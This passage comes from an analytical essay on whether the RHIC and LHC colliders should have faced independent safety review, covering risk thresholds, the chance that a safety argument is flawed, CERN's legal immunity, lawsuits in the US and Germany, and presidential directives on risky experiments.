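Counting future people lowers the ceiling again. If 10 billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, each living a century, losing the Earth would mean losing about 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population. The ceiling then drops to 10⁻²² a year. Kent admitted that this step was controversial "in all sorts of ways", but it had some support in existing policy because the British board's guidelines gave people at any time in the future at least as much protection as people alive today.

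Of the bounds in the table, only the one for vacuum decay falls below either ceiling. Even the strongest bound from the Moon is too high. But the panel relied mainly on theory, which gave far smaller figures. Jaffe and colleagues estimated the chance that RHIC would ever make a negatively charged strangelet as heavy as 20 protons and neutrons at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. A second model, which treats the collision as a hot gas that cools, gave a much higher yield for a positively charged strangelet of that size, one in 2 × 10²⁷ collisions. That is still only a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance over RHIC's lifetime, and the negative kind would be rarer. RHIC easily passes Kent's test if numbers like these can be trusted, but much of the later argument was about whether they should be.

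### Reasons to leave the risk alone

Critics also told Kent that he had counted the risk but ignored the benefits of the research. He thought this partly fair. RHIC would improve our understanding of matter, and it had some small chance, perhaps well above 10⁻¹⁵, of leading to a discovery that saved a great many lives, so a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ might be too strict. But the thought experiment about 120 certain deaths already allows for the benefits, because people would refuse the bargain knowing what RHIC was for. And anyone who argues from the benefits concedes that the risk is large enough to need justifying. The laboratories had instead claimed that it was negligible, and nobody had publicly made the argument from benefits.

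Another reply was that people don't try to maximise their own life expectancy. They climb mountains and smoke, and perhaps humanity as a whole should be equally relaxed about risk. Kent called this arguable, but answered that public policy counts lives because more people agree on their value than on anything else, and he saw no consensus on a replacement. One could add that climbers mainly risk their own lives.

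The most influential reply inside the laboratories compared the risk with that from asteroids. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ a year and might well wipe out our species. Since we might survive, the natural risk of extinction from such impacts is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk below about 10⁻⁹ is acceptable because we already face a greater natural risk. Kent reports that several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed using the test to defend the bounds, and he cites a February 2000 Brookhaven memo about it to the director, John Marburger.

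The trio's yearly figure for RHIC is twice the limit, and the panel's weakest Moon bound, 10⁻⁶ a year, is a thousand times the limit. Kent also rejected the principle. He argued that although everyone alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, an industry that killed an extra 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that far more people die naturally. He added that asteroid impacts might be avoidable, because people were already working on ways to deflect asteroids. He conceded that many thoughtful people found the comparison reasonable, and he did not claim to have settled the matter.

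Governments do sometimes build institutions for very unlikely harms, which also counts against the idea that low probability explains the lack of one here. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that governments spend heavily on assessing the risk of a large asteroid impact, although experts put its probability at about one in a billion a year. The British waste rules likewise required operators to control a one-in-a-million chance of killing a handful of people.

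### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and his co-authors, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were interested in what a very small number in a safety report means. Suppose the experts calculate that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if their argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and call A the statement that the argument is sound. The total risk is then

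P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given that A is true. The first half of the sum is the risk if the argument is sound, times the chance that it is. The second half is the risk if the argument is unsound, times the chance of that.

In their example, the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The first half of the sum is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second half is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

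The guess of 1 in 1,000 for a serious flaw can be compared with a study of biomedical journals cited by Ord and colleagues, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. The rate of serious flaws could be higher than that, because retraction catches only the worst errors, or lower in physics, which may be more reliable than medicine. Ord and colleagues sort errors into three kinds: mistakes in the calculation, in the model of the particular situation, and in the underlying theory. Their example of a mistaken model is the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos were excellent physicists with every reason to get the yield right, but they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected reactions involving one form of lithium in the bomb. The fallout killed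 a Japanese fisherman.

The case for RHIC was open to the same doubt. By their count, the CERN trio needed about 30 steps to get from cosmic rays to a bound of 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the bound. The argument did contain an error, because it overlooked the fact that nobody can be alive to observe the destruction of their own planet. Even in a universe where such disasters were common, every surviving observer would look back on an unbroken record of safety. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, noticed this in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, they got a bound below 10⁻¹² a year, which is stronger than the trio's. Experts can therefore overlook a gap in a published safety argument for years,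 though correcting this one turned out not to reveal any danger.

The main objection to the formula is that the risk given a flawed argument, which the second half of the sum depends on, may also be tiny. Finding a mistake in a proof that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge more likely to fall. Similarly, Jaffe and colleagues argued that the loopholes their critics raised weakened the evidence from the Moon and stars but did not make a dangerous strangelet easier to produce. The 1 in 1,000 in the example is a large number, because it implies that one of every thousand colliders with a faulty safety report would destroy its planet.

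We can put rough numbers on the objection for strangelets. Suppose that without the safety argument we would give each of the panel's four conditions for a disaster a 1 in 100 chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 1 in 100 million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument, the formula then gives a total risk only about 1 per cent above the report's one in a billion. But if a single misunderstanding of quark matter would make all four true together, as Calogero feared it might, the chance could be close to 1 in 100. The total risk would then be about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure. We need physics to decide which estimate is right and what kind of flaw is likely. An arithmetic slip wouldn't change what we know about quarks, but a failure of the theory would undermine several reassurances at once.

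Ord and colleagues agree that the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest term to estimate, and that we have "very little idea" what it should be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 per cent. They wanted the laboratory to argue for so low a value before anyone relied on it. I think they are right that a safety report should include such an argument, but I don't think they have shown that the value is high.

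Decisions about risk commonly depend on rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and refusing to choose is itself a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk in public life, discusses objections to acting on uncertain probabilities, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch without large statistical trials to support them. Ord and colleagues argue that taking tiny probabilities seriously would not forbid every act. We know of no mechanism by which dropping a pencil could cause disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. By contrast, there was a known mechanism for a strangelet disaster. The Brookhaven panel thought strangelets extremely unlikely, but it knew of "no absolute barrier" to the growth of a dangerous one if a collision ever made it.

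Extra safety arguments help if they can't all fail for the same reason. Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 paper by Giddings and Mangano on black holes because it adds a third argument to evaporation and the survival of dense stars. Black holes that failed to evaporate should also be unable to shed their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have left charged ones trapped inside the Earth, which has survived. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, but physicists have never published a figure for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. The total risk can be that low only if the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰. I don't see how anyone could know that about any human argument, though the true risk may well be zero.

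### What would a review have cost?

Outside review would have been cheap by the standards of particle physics. CERN spent 910.9 million Swiss francs in 2008, according to *The Black Hole Case*. Paying ten specialists 200,000 francs each to spend a year looking for flaws in the safety case would have cost 2 million francs, less than the laboratory spent in an average day.

Delay would have cost far more, but a review would have caused delay only if it started late. CERN began planning the LHC in the early 1980s and first ran it in 2008. RHIC's conceptual design dates from 1986, and Hut and Rees already had that proposal in mind when they examined vacuum decay in 1983. There was plenty of time to review the strangelet risk during the engineering work. Kent thought that more theoretical research, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments before the full run, could almost certainly have tightened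 the bounds on RHIC's risk a great deal.

If we value a life at only 1 million francs, a review costing 2 million francs pays for itself by preventing two expected deaths. With 6 billion people at stake, that requires a 1 in 3 billion chance that the collider would destroy the Earth and the review would stop it. But nervous reviewers might also cancel a safe machine. If the chance of that is 1 in 100 and the lost research is worth ten years of CERN's budget, the review has to prevent about 93 expected deaths, which requires a chance of about 1 in 65 million. On either calculation, someone who accepts Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ will think the review a waste of money, while someone who accepts the one-in-a-million total from the Oxford example will think it a bargain. The decision again depends on how likely disaster is if the safety argument is flawed.

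A review is also useful when it finds no errors. Ord and colleagues suggest that independent replication and Calogero's red and blue teams could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. In their example, with the physics unchanged, reducing the chance of a flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 lowers the total risk from one in a million to about one in 90 million.

The cost of a review can't explain why there wasn't one, and the low probability of disaster explains less than it seems to. Jaffe and colleagues thought the danger from strangelets was immeasurably small, but greater at the older heavy-ion machines at Brookhaven and CERN than at RHIC. They wrote that people could have raised the question before those machines started, but that as far as they knew, nobody had previously studied the catastrophe in detail. If perceived probability had decided which experiments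 got a review, the older machines would have been reviewed first. RHIC got its review because of a newspaper headline and two letters to a magazine.

Low probability did matter once a review had reported it. The laboratory asks physicists it has chosen how big the risk is. They answer that it is negligible, so nobody pays for a second opinion, although that is the most likely way to discover that the first was wrong. The formula shows that this problem is worst when the reported risk is lowest. If a laboratory reports a risk of 1 in 10, an undetected flaw makes little difference to the total. If it reports one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw may be nearly all the risk there is. Yet a government is less likely to ask for a check on the lower figure.

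Kent objected that the scientists the laboratory consulted had both estimated the risk and judged whether it was acceptable. They applied their own criteria, which might not match the views of the public or of experts on risk. The Brookhaven panel had declined to name an acceptable limit, so nobody had compared RHIC's risk with a stated threshold.

One way out of the circle is to base the decision to review on something other than the estimated risk. The panel came close to suggesting this when it wrote that black holes and vacuum decay ought to be considered every time a new facility opens up a higher range of energies. Such a rule would require a review whenever a machine reached a new energy, whatever risk its builders estimated.

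## Could anyone have required CERN to accept an outside review?

A rule requiring outside review of every new collider needs somebody with the power to enforce it. Governments have that power over most dangerous workplaces. If a chemical plant near Geneva alarmed the Swiss authorities, they could send in inspectors and, if necessary, close it. They can't do that to CERN, because in law it doesn't belong to Switzerland or any other country.

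### A laboratory made by treaty

Twelve European governments founded CERN under a convention dated 1 July 1953, and by 2008 it had 20 member states. That year Daniel Lübbert, a physicist in the German parliament's research service, examined who could stop a project like the LHC against the will of the people building it. He concluded in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (2008), a paper for members of parliament, that no single government could control CERN's decisions. The European Union couldn't either, because CERN is not an EU institution and the European Commission is only an observer there.

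According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN's agreements with its two host states, Switzerland (1955) and France (1973), give it immunity from legal process and make its grounds, buildings and archives inviolable, so officials may not enter or search them without its consent. A 2004 protocol also makes CERN immune in the courts of its member states when it is carrying out its official activities, which include running a collider.

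Most intergovernmental organisations have immunities of this kind, since otherwise the host country's courts could control a body that belongs to all its members. In return, they have to offer private parties some other way of settling disputes. The Swiss agreement requires CERN to provide "appropriate methods of settlement", and the French one requires arbitration for disputes that don't concern contracts. Johnson, who wrote *The Black Hole Case*, knew of no LHC opponent who had asked for arbitration by 2009. He thought asking might well be pointless, because CERN controls the form the arbitration takes.

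That leaves the CERN Council, where Germany, which paid about a fifth of the budget, had one vote like every other member state. A simple majority settles most questions, so eleven governments could have ordered an outside review of the LHC. The opponents had no seat on the Council and went to court instead.

### The lawsuit in Hawaii

Walter Wagner, whose letter had helped start the alarm over RHIC, sued in Hawaii in March 2008 together with Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. They had no lawyer. CERN's treaties don't protect it in the United States, but the plaintiffs focused on the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. In *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, Cuniberti (2008) notes that one of them told the *New York Times* he didn't know whether CERN would appear in court. He had added it to the suit to save money.

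The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to publish a study of environmental effects before it undertakes a "major Federal action". The case depended on whether America's part in the LHC was major enough. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered how much the government had paid and how much control it had.

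The US government had contributed $531 million towards construction, $450 million from the DOE and the rest from the National Science Foundation. It put the total cost at $5.84 billion, which makes the American share about 9 per cent. Courts had found shares of 10, 6 and 1.6 per cent too small in earlier cases. The foundation also expected to spend $87 million on running the detectors, and the DOE had budgeted $63 million for 2008 and $72 million for 2009. Gillmor left these sums out because the test covers only money that an agency has irrevocably committed.

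The US government had even less control. Under an agreement of December 1997, the United States helped to build 38 of the collider's roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of its four detectors. In return it could attend Council meetings and receive the papers, but it had no vote and no say in how CERN ran the machine. On 26 September 2008, a couple of weeks after CERN first switched on the collider, Gillmor ruled that the US role was not a major federal action and that she had no jurisdiction.

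The judge didn't rule on whether the LHC was safe. The US government, which had spent half a billion dollars on the machine, maintained that it was. To support this, a DOE official attached the 2008 report of LSAG, CERN's own safety group. The judge also considered a brief from Sheldon Glashow, Richard Wilson and Frank Wilczek, who had all publicly defended RHIC nine years earlier.

The government also argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late. According to Tan, a law-review editor who followed the case, it said that any duty to study the LHC had arisen in 1997 or 1998, when the agencies committed themselves to the project, and had since expired. If so, the time for suing ran out before CERN produced the safety report the government was relying on. Gillmor didn't need to decide this point.

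Wagner appealed, and in August 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* that he had no standing to sue. A plaintiff has to show a credible threat of harm, and the judges thought he had shown only a speculative fear. They added that even a real threat wouldn't have helped him, because the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to the lack of an American environmental study. No ruling could bind CERN either, since nobody had properly served it with the lawsuit.

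A successful lawsuit would not have produced an independent review. Under the Act, the agency responsible for a project writes the study, so the DOE would have assessed a collider it had helped to pay for and could not switch off. Johnson thought the Act could have required at most a pause in the LHC programme while the agency prepared its study, though the delay might have given opponents time to stir up public opinion.

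Gillmor was more sympathetic than her ruling suggests. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". Quoting the Supreme Court, she added that the place for policy disagreements was "the political process". This was reasonable advice, because although Congress had no vote at CERN, it paid the American contribution and could have made the next instalment conditional on an outside review.

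### Could another American court have stopped it?

Gillmor's ruling applied to one statute. Cuniberti, a specialist in which country's courts may hear a case, was disappointed that she could settle the case entirely on American domestic grounds. The plaintiffs had never argued any other basis for jurisdiction, and Cuniberti pointed out that a state court might still have had jurisdiction.

*The Black Hole Case* sets out a detailed route through the American courts. A state court can hear a claim against a foreign organisation that does business in the state. CERN couldn't afford to process all the LHC's data itself, so it had spread the computing around the world. American sites were due to handle a quarter of the data, half of that at Fermilab, outside Chicago. Johnson thought this was more than enough to give an Illinois court jurisdiction.

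The plaintiffs would then have needed to show that CERN was breaking a rule. Johnson imagines a "Worldwide Accelerator Safety Administration" whose standards had the force of law. If a collider violated them, getting an injunction would be simple. No such body existed, so a plaintiff would have to ask a judge to forbid something merely because it was dangerous. American courts have done this only occasionally. During the Second World War, a railway in Kentucky sued a coal company whose mining might bring a mountainside down on the track. The trial judge refused to intervene because a landslide would hit a train only by an unlikely coincidence. In 1946 the appeals court reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

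A judge who took that line with CERN would have had to decide whether the danger was real enough to take seriously. To halt an activity before a full trial, some courts require only that the case raise "serious questions" and that the harm to the plaintiff greatly outweigh the harm to the defendant. Losing the Earth outweighs any delay to a physics programme. But even after long study, when he could follow much of the physics, Johnson didn't feel able to say which side was right. A judge might have ten days. Expert witnesses wouldn't settle the question either, because in his view they all feared for either their livelihoods or their lives.

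Don Lincoln, a Fermilab physicist who also worked on one of the LHC's experiments, told Cartlidge that an adversarial trial could give undue weight to arguments the science didn't support. He didn't want a project's fate to "rest on a silver tongue". Lincoln had an interest in the outcome, but his objection was fair, because a trial leaves the decision to somebody who can't check either side's experts. Calogero's red team would also have argued one side, but to people who could follow the physics.

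A court order would have been harder to enforce than to get. An Illinois judge could have told Fermilab to stop processing data, but the collider was under Swiss and French soil, on premises that those countries had promised not to enter.

### Suing the owners

The European cases targeted the people in charge more directly. Schröter, a German citizen living in Zurich, first sued CERN in the Zurich district court in 2008, but the Swiss courts dismissed the claim because of CERN's immunity. She also sued the German government, asking the court to make Germany use its position as a CERN member state to get the LHC's energy limited to levels that older machines had already reached. She believed that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left.

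The administrative court in Cologne turned her down in September 2008, and a higher court did the same later that year. Both found that the government had assessed the risk and was entitled not to intervene. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint on 18 February 2010 (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2010). The judges accepted that she couldn't wait for an ordinary trial, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before the trial finished and, if she was right, nobody would survive, so they did not reject her complaint on a technicality.

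They also set out how safe such an experiment has to be, which neither the Brookhaven panel nor CERN had done. Under the German constitution the state must protect life, and the greater the possible harm, the smaller the probability at which it has to act. It must be practically impossible, according to current science, for a scientific project to cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" size. If specialists can't fully rule out a comprehensible route to such a disaster, the state must take precautions, and it must stop taking part in the dangerous activity if it is involved.

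That rule would be demanding if courts checked whether experiments met it, but the judges left the checking to the government. In their view, a court can't settle a scientific controversy. It can only ask whether the government considered the defensible opinions and reached a conclusion. The government had concluded that the LHC posed no danger, and most of the scientists who had looked at the question agreed. Even the minority claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their scenarios.

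Schröter lost because she was, in words quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about." Some of her supporting ideas had never appeared in a scientific publication or even been worked out in outline. The judges refused to let the size of the feared disaster make up for this. Otherwise, anyone could block any research by inventing a catastrophe to fit it and demanding that the state disprove it. The judges contrasted her case with earlier ones about nuclear power, where nobody disputed that the radioactivity was deadly and the question was whether engineers could contain it.

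This is a sensible defence against cranks, but here it puts the burden on the wrong person. Anyone who suspects a flaw in the physics must develop the suspicion to a professional standard before the state has to act. The people best able to do that are particle physicists, most of whom hoped to use the results. An independent review would have paid somebody to look for a flaw before any citizen had to find one.

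Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also didn't decide whether Germany must protect its citizens from a danger created by an international organisation to which it belongs. If it doesn't have to, a government could escape a constitutional duty by running an experiment jointly with its neighbours.

The higher administrative court of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia rejected the case again in 2012. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes a rough translation of the ruling, which held that, given CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008, the state of science made a hazard "impossible". The reports may well have been right, but the court was supposed to check whether the German government had done its duty, and the evidence it cited came from two groups that CERN had appointed.

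Another application, against Austria, also a CERN member state, went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg in August 2008. Its supporters included the German chemist Otto Rössler. The applicants asked for an emergency order to halt the start-up. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the court refused in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. Tan reported that the court let the rest of the application, on the rights to life and to family life, continue while CERN went ahead.

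### What the host states do check

CERN is immune from Swiss courts, but it still accepts some outside supervision. According to Lübbert, Switzerland and France have a special role in approving new facilities, which includes formal environmental impact assessments under their own laws. These cover what he calls conventional risks: air and water pollution, waste, noise, and lorry traffic during construction. CERN needs land, tunnels and goodwill from its hosts, and it has accepted these checks as part of the arrangement.

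Lübbert didn't think the end of the world could sensibly be added to the list. He argued that each scenario was specific to one accelerator and would probably never come up again in the same form, so a fixed procedure would be useless and each case would need its own examination. But strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay had all come up at Brookhaven in 1999, and all three are in the appendix to his own paper on the LHC. The details change with the energy of the machine, as they did when extra dimensions made black holes conceivable at CERN. Even so, a procedure could specify who chooses the reviewers, when they start and who receives their report, and none of that depends on the accelerator.

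He was more sympathetic to the critics' wish for a neutral body. He wrote that nobody could seriously doubt the competence of CERN's reviewers, but that one could suspect them of being close to the laboratory. He thought an external review could satisfy the critics only partly, because the field is so specialised.

### Why didn't the owners ask?

CERN's legal position explains why Wagner, Schröter and Rössler failed, but not why the member states never commissioned a review of their own. They could have put a motion to the Council, without a new treaty or a court. The Council showed in 2008 that it could ask for a second opinion, when its President referred the safety report to the Scientific Policy Committee. It could also have asked physicists with no connection to CERN, and told them to start in 1998.

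The way the Council works probably made it less likely that a member state would demand an outside review. Each state sends two delegates, one for the government that pays and one for the country's scientists, and the two share a single vote. A finance ministry that wanted outsiders to examine the LHC would first have had to persuade its country's other delegate, who represented the scientists waiting to use it. Lübbert adds that the Council seeks consensus where it can, though a majority is enough. A lone government with doubts would have been holding up nineteen others over a danger that its own physicists dismissed.

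A single country could still have investigated the risk itself, and Lübbert's paper shows how little that required. He had a physics degree and worked for a parliament. CERN hadn't chosen him and couldn't have stopped him. He examined four catastrophe scenarios and found that in all likelihood there was no real danger. His paper was a desk study by one man, much less thorough than a red team's review, and its readers could influence only one vote in twenty. He finished it on 30 June 2008 and revised it on 5 September, less than a week before CERN switched on the machine.

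## Could anyone have required Brookhaven to accept an outside review?

Brookhaven's director picked the reviewers and received their report, much as happened at CERN. But no treaty protected Brookhaven. RHIC stood on Long Island, a federal department owned it, and Congress paid for it. If CERN escaped an outside review mainly because no single country controlled it, requiring one at Brookhaven should have been easier. Congress, the courts and the president all had some power over the laboratory, but the law had gaps nearly everywhere they might have used it.

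### A department that regulated itself

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission to take over the wartime bomb project, and let it write its own safety rules. Johnson describes how badly this worked. Over the following decades the commission and its successors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and allowed millions of gallons of waste to reach groundwater. They also ran medical experiments on people without their knowledge, including injections of plutonium.

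Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new, independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and the research programmes went to a separate agency, which became the DOE three years later. Congress gave the NRC power over the commercial use of nuclear energy and materials, but no authority over the DOE apart from a few exceptions, such as a limited role in storing high-level waste. Private companies that wanted to run reactors now needed approval from a regulator with no stake in their success, while the DOE kept the old commission's right to regulate itself, so its laboratories still had no outside regulator.

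Johnson compares this with the rule that a judge who owns part of a company must step aside when that company is in court. He also calls it moral hazard, in which people spend carelessly because somebody else is paying. The physicists at RHIC would have died along with everyone else, but they stood to gain far more than most people from the experiment and carried only a tiny share of the possible loss.

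Legislation proposed in the 1990s would have put the DOE under other agencies, chiefly the NRC, and an NRC task force ran a pilot programme to see how that would work. In 1999, the year of the strangelet alarm, the task force published its report, NUREG-1708. It recommended that the NRC take over, because external regulation would "eliminate the inherent conflict of interest arising from self-regulation". The task force also expected the DOE to gain credibility and to develop a safety culture closer to that of commercial nuclear companies. Officials therefore understood the conflict of interest and had a remedy ready, but Johnson reports that the effort then stalled, and he doesn't explain why.

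Giving the NRC power over Brookhaven might not have helped much with strangelets. The task force was concerned with nuclear facilities and the ordinary dangers of radiation, and the NRC's inspectors knew about shielding and waste, not the stability of quark matter. But the NRC had no experiments waiting for beam time at RHIC, and it could have hired physicists who had none either.

### Wagner goes to court

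Walter Wagner sued in May 1999, before Brookhaven had appointed its panel and two months before *Scientific American* printed his letter. He asked a federal court in San Francisco to stop RHIC because of the "risk of death". A lawsuit would have been an obvious step against a private company, but nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. The government's lawyers invoked it in May 2000.

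The San Francisco case produced one more expert critic, H. Kimball Hansen, a retired astronomer from Brigham Young University. He swore an affidavit calling the CERN trio's use of supernovae "wholly faulty", but no judge ever assessed his argument. The court published no opinion in the case and never ruled on immunity.

Wagner had meanwhile filed a second suit in New York, in March 2000, against the company that ran Brookhaven for the DOE. This time he relied only on the National Environmental Policy Act, the statute he would later use against the LHC. The court dismissed it at the end of May because he had already brought a similar case in San Francisco. Neither court considered whether the collider was safe.

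### Could a better lawsuit have worked?

Congress has waived the government's immunity to several kinds of lawsuit, and a different plaintiff could have tried one of these. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government when an employee's carelessness injures them. But it provides only money after the injury, which would be useless if the world had ended. It also exempts "discretionary functions", which are decisions involving policy judgement, and courts have interpreted this exemption broadly. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected claims from people who said fallout from nuclear tests had made them ill. The judges held that safety decisions were part of the policy of testing, and that a court would be "ill-equipped" to evaluate them.

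A case from 2012 shows how far the exemption now reaches. Debra Kohl, a police bomb technician from Nashville, was attending a training programme run by Oak Ridge, another DOE laboratory. She was leaning into a wrecked car when a government employee pulled on the opposite door with a winch. Part of the door came loose and the car hit her head, leaving her with lasting headaches and cognitive problems. The court called it a close case but decided that using the winch was a policy choice about how to run the experiment. Johnson concludes that if this counts as discretion, the decision to run a particle accelerator almost certainly does too.

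The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, offered a better chance. It requires courts to set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, but exempts actions the law leaves to an agency's discretion. Legal scholars still disagree about how to reconcile the two provisions. In 1971 the Supreme Court read the exemption narrowly and allowed a challenge to a highway through a park in Memphis. Later decisions have made it easier for judges to turn away a case because it would be hard to review.

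Someone challenging RHIC under this Act could have argued that the DOE had relied on a report that called a risk bound of 1 in 10,000 comfortable, and that no reasonable agency would have accepted that reasoning. Johnson thinks a judge who wasn't put off by the physics could have heard the argument, but no judge was obliged to, and he expects most would have looked for a way to avoid it.

He attributes much of the difficulty to timing. Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in June 1946, a few weeks before it created the Atomic Energy Commission, and the tort statute dates from the same year. Legislators were thinking of agencies that license companies and set rules, and of traffic accidents involving postal trucks. They had no experience of a government department operating a machine that might endanger people on other continents.

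The remaining possibility is the environmental statute, which applies to an agency's own projects but governs only the agency's procedure. Legal Planet's *Maxing Out NEPA*, a commentary on how the statute would apply to research on cooling the planet artificially, explains that an agency must take a "hard look" at the environmental consequences of its plans and describe the alternatives. If it hasn't, a court can send the study back and may halt the project in the meantime. Once the agency has done so, it may still choose the more harmful option. In a 1983 case the Supreme Court also held that agencies need not analyse a risk by itself, with no physical change to the environment. The DOE might have used that ruling to argue for leaving strangelets out of its study altogether. The National Science Foundation's rules describe the long-term effects of new knowledge as "basically speculative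 and unknowable in advance".

According to the commentary, agencies are free to do more than the statute requires. A department can examine a whole research programme before starting it, take public comments, and make promises that courts will then enforce. So the DOE could have used the statute to open RHIC's risk to outside scrutiny years before the first beam, but nobody could have forced it to commission an independent review under that law.

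### Kennedy's memorandum

A president can direct his own departments without a court or a new statute, and one had already given instructions that seem to fit RHIC. On 17 April 1963 John F. Kennedy approved the White House's *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects* (1963), also known as National Security Action Memorandum 235. He sent it to the heads of the departments and agencies that ran or paid for such work, including the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

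It covered large experiments that might have "significant or protracted effects on the physical or biological environment". Kennedy also included experiments that could merely lead people, at home or abroad, to allege such effects, even if the agency was confident that "such allegations would in fact prove to be unfounded". His eight numbered paragraphs then set out the procedure:

1. The head of the agency tells the president's science adviser about the experiment early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel it.
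2. The agency gives the adviser a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and of its possible direct and indirect effects.
3. The adviser checks that the agency has weighed the need for the experiment properly against the possible harm.
4. The adviser recommends a course of action to the president. If the information is inadequate, he can ask the agency for further studies or undertake an independent one.
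5. No experiment that may have significant or protracted adverse effects goes ahead without the president's prior approval.
6. Experiments with major implications for national security, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere, also go to the national security adviser, who decides case by case how to review them.
7. After approval, the government explains the experiment to the public early and widely, as far as national security allows.
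8. The government may consult the National Academy of Sciences and international bodies about experiments that might do harm outside the United States, but it keeps the final decision.

This comes closer to independent review than anything that happened at Brookhaven in 1999. The notice comes early, the person who reads it can stop the work, and the science adviser can order a study that the laboratory doesn't control. The second paragraph would also have required the DOE to argue explicitly within government that RHIC's benefits justified its risk. In public, the laboratories claimed only that the risk was negligible.

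The clause about allegations matters most. A laboratory's own low estimate of a risk usually removes any reason for a second opinion, but under Kennedy's rule the agency's confidence was irrelevant. RHIC would almost certainly have qualified under the 1963 wording, since Wagner's lawsuit was a domestic allegation and the *Sunday Times* headline was a foreign one. The German constitutional court worried that any crank could block research by inventing a catastrophe, but under Kennedy's rule an allegation would only have meant sending the science adviser a file. It isn't clear that the fifth paragraph, on the president's approval, applied to an experiment that nobody in government thought harmful.

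The procedure had weaknesses too. It relied on the head of the agency to report an experiment, and if he didn't, the science adviser might never hear of it. The adviser worked for the president, whose administration was paying for the research. The public would learn about an experiment only after the president had approved it. The memorandum was also classified as confidential, so while it was secret, no outsider could ask why an agency had ignored it.

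Kennedy didn't name the event that prompted the memorandum. His one example is nuclear testing in the atmosphere, but a copy survives in a Kennedy Library file on space activities, which suggests that his staff also had experiments in space in mind.

### The directive that replaced it

In December 1977, Jimmy Carter's National Security Council issued Presidential Directive 25 on the same subject. The Aerospace Corporation's *Space Policy Archive* lists it under a title that covers experiments with "Possible Large-Scale Adverse Environmental Effects" as well as nuclear launches into space. In Kennedy's title, "large-scale" had described the experiments instead of their effects. If the text followed the title, Carter's directive was aimed at the kind of danger people alleged at RHIC, that a collision between two atomic nuclei might affect the whole planet.

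The directive was almost certainly in force when RHIC started. The White House amended it in 1995 and 1996. In August 2019, Donald Trump signed the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, which replaced only the directive's ninth numbered paragraph, on nuclear launches. Replacing one paragraph of a lapsed directive would have had little point, so the paragraphs on experiments were apparently still in force nearly twenty years after RHIC's first collisions.

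Whether the directive covered RHIC depends partly on whether it kept Kennedy's clause about allegations. If the clause was kept, the DOE should have reported the collider to the White House by the summer of 1999, however sure its physicists were that it was safe. Without the clause, the department could reasonably have said that the experiment had no possible large-scale effects, so there was nothing to report. Johnson's survey of the legal limits on agency experiments doesn't mention the directive, so it doesn't show whether anyone at the DOE considered it. Officials may have told the science adviser about RHIC without announcing it, so the lack of public discussion isn't evidence that they broke the rule.

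### Plutonium on the way to Saturn

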